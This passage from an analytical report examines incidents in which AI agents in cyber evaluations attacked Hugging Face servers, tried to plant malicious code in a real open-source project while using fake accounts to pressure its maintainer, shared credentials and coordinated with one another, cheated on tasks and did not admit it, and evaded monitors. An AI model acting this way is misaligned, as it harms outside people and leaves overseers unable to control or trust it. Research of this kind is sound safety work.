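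Two other comparisons suggest that capability was not the main cause. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, although OpenAI describes the two as similar in scale. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it started, so the share of each model's agents that joined the attack is unknown. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make such compromises more than 100 times less likely.

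A hundredfold reduction is strong evidence that a model's conduct depends on more than its ability to plan, but it might not have prevented the break-in. If 5% of 20,000 agents were willing to attack outside systems, such a reduction would still leave ten. Ten might have been enough, since a single agent set up the message board that 1,200 later used.

A more capable planner might also have skipped this attack, which was based on a mistake about the scorer. An agent that understood its situation better would have submitted the false result and stopped. Hugging Face would have been safer, but OpenAI would have received a meaningless high score and might not have noticed.

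### Mythos 5 and a real software project

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were turned off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI found that some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

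According to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, AISI ran the evaluation 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

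In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The agent judged in its reasoning that the website hosting the project was probably real. But it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

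One could therefore read the attack partly as a mistake about who was real. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. But an agent that thought the website was probably real had good reason to be careful with its users. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attacked. The study's title, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), implies that the episode was more than a misunderstanding.

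In another run, according to iTnews, a Mythos 5 agent published its own account's login details so that other agents running the same test could use them, and later left instructions for how they should coordinate. This resembles the cooperation at Hugging Face on a much smaller scale. Directly comparing the 17 actions by Mythos 5 with the two by GPT-5.6 Sol would require knowing how many of the 122 runs each model had.

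### Comparisons across models

Incidents show what a model can do under particular conditions, but finding a trend requires running the same test on several models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counted how often models broke the rules of AISI's cyber tasks to reach a solution. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time without being told to. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI concluded that the details of a model's training strongly affect its cheating.

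AISI used another AI model to find the cheating, and it warns that this monitor may have missed cases. Asking the models themselves would have worked less well, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. As at OpenAI, some of the worst conduct occurred when a task was impossible. In one evaluation, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model being tested tried so persistently to reach AISI's own systems that it set off a security alert.

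Models sometimes broke rules they recognised. AISI found cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Often, models did not mention the cheating in their reasoning at all.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the more capable of two models behaved better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also much less likely to cause damage, such as data loss or unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI had changed the model's training to improve its conduct, from the initial training data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

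GPT-6 Astra did not receive more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI did not find more cheating among the more capable models. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, which is that better planning makes conduct worse regardless of training.

But these comparisons do not rule out a harmful effect of capability, because the models also differed in their training. If better planning doubled a model's rate of misconduct from 40% to 80%, and improved training cut that to a tenth, the final rate would be 8%. Anyone who saw only the first and last rates would miss the harmful effect of planning. Both results are compatible with the weak reading, on which capability makes an existing flaw more damaging.

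The choice of test can also reverse a comparison. Later in September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This result and OpenAI's can both be true, because a model might behave better in ordinary work and worse in the rarer situations where an attack would help it finish a task.

Rates of misbehavior also don't measure how much damage each act does. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If it misbehaved half as often as its predecessor but did more than twice as much damage each time, the total harm would rise. AISI likewise says that cheating could do more damage as models improve, even if its rate stays constant.

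Even a low rate can be dangerous when companies run many agents, especially if the agents can communicate. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery quickly spread to hundreds of others.

### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements assume that models behave in tests as they would elsewhere, but a model that realises it is being tested may behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers to weigh its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's awareness that it is being tested.

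If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results could greatly understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test cases and suspects a test in 95% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, it would also misbehave in 3% of cases in real use. But the same test result could come from a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 60% of the remaining 5% of cases.

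The second possibility is extreme, since a model can mention that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If only 5% of runs lack suspicion, they need many runs, because 1,000 would include only 50 without it.

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse, attacking freely because it believes nobody will get hurt. Anthropic investigated four incidents in its own cyber evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. When Claude scanned 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, it found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This suggests that such cases are rare, though a Claude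 model was judging the conduct of other Claude models.

Test awareness could therefore distort the results in either direction. A model may behave unusually well if it suspects an alignment test, or unusually badly if it suspects a hacking exercise. A difference in rates between two models could partly reflect what each believed about its situation.

Developers may also have trained newer models on situations similar to the tests. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how one of them related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

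Misconduct may also be getting harder to detect. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 80% of the first model's misconduct but only 40% of the second's, the second will appear to have misbehaved half as often. OpenAI's other tests also found GPT-6 Astra better behaved, so weaker monitoring probably does not explain the whole improvement.

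### The distance from catastrophe

None of these acts came close to disempowering humanity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached dozens of its servers but obtained only limited private data, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The agents often got in one another's way. Many of the most important ones stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. People still controlled the computers the agents ran on and could cut off the agents' access.

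The agents also aimed only to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found that they tried hard to deceive the automated scorer but rarely showed any interest in deceiving people. Nothing in the records suggests a plan to take lasting control of anything. To cause the permanent disempowerment Carlsmith describes, a system would need a goal that was still worth pursuing after the test ended, and the ability to keep its gains when people resisted.

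People might have been slow to notice a more ambitious attack. One of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of the message board and of unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how serious those signs were. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company began stopping the evaluation only on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had begun in earnest. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring depends heavily on agents writing down what they are doing.
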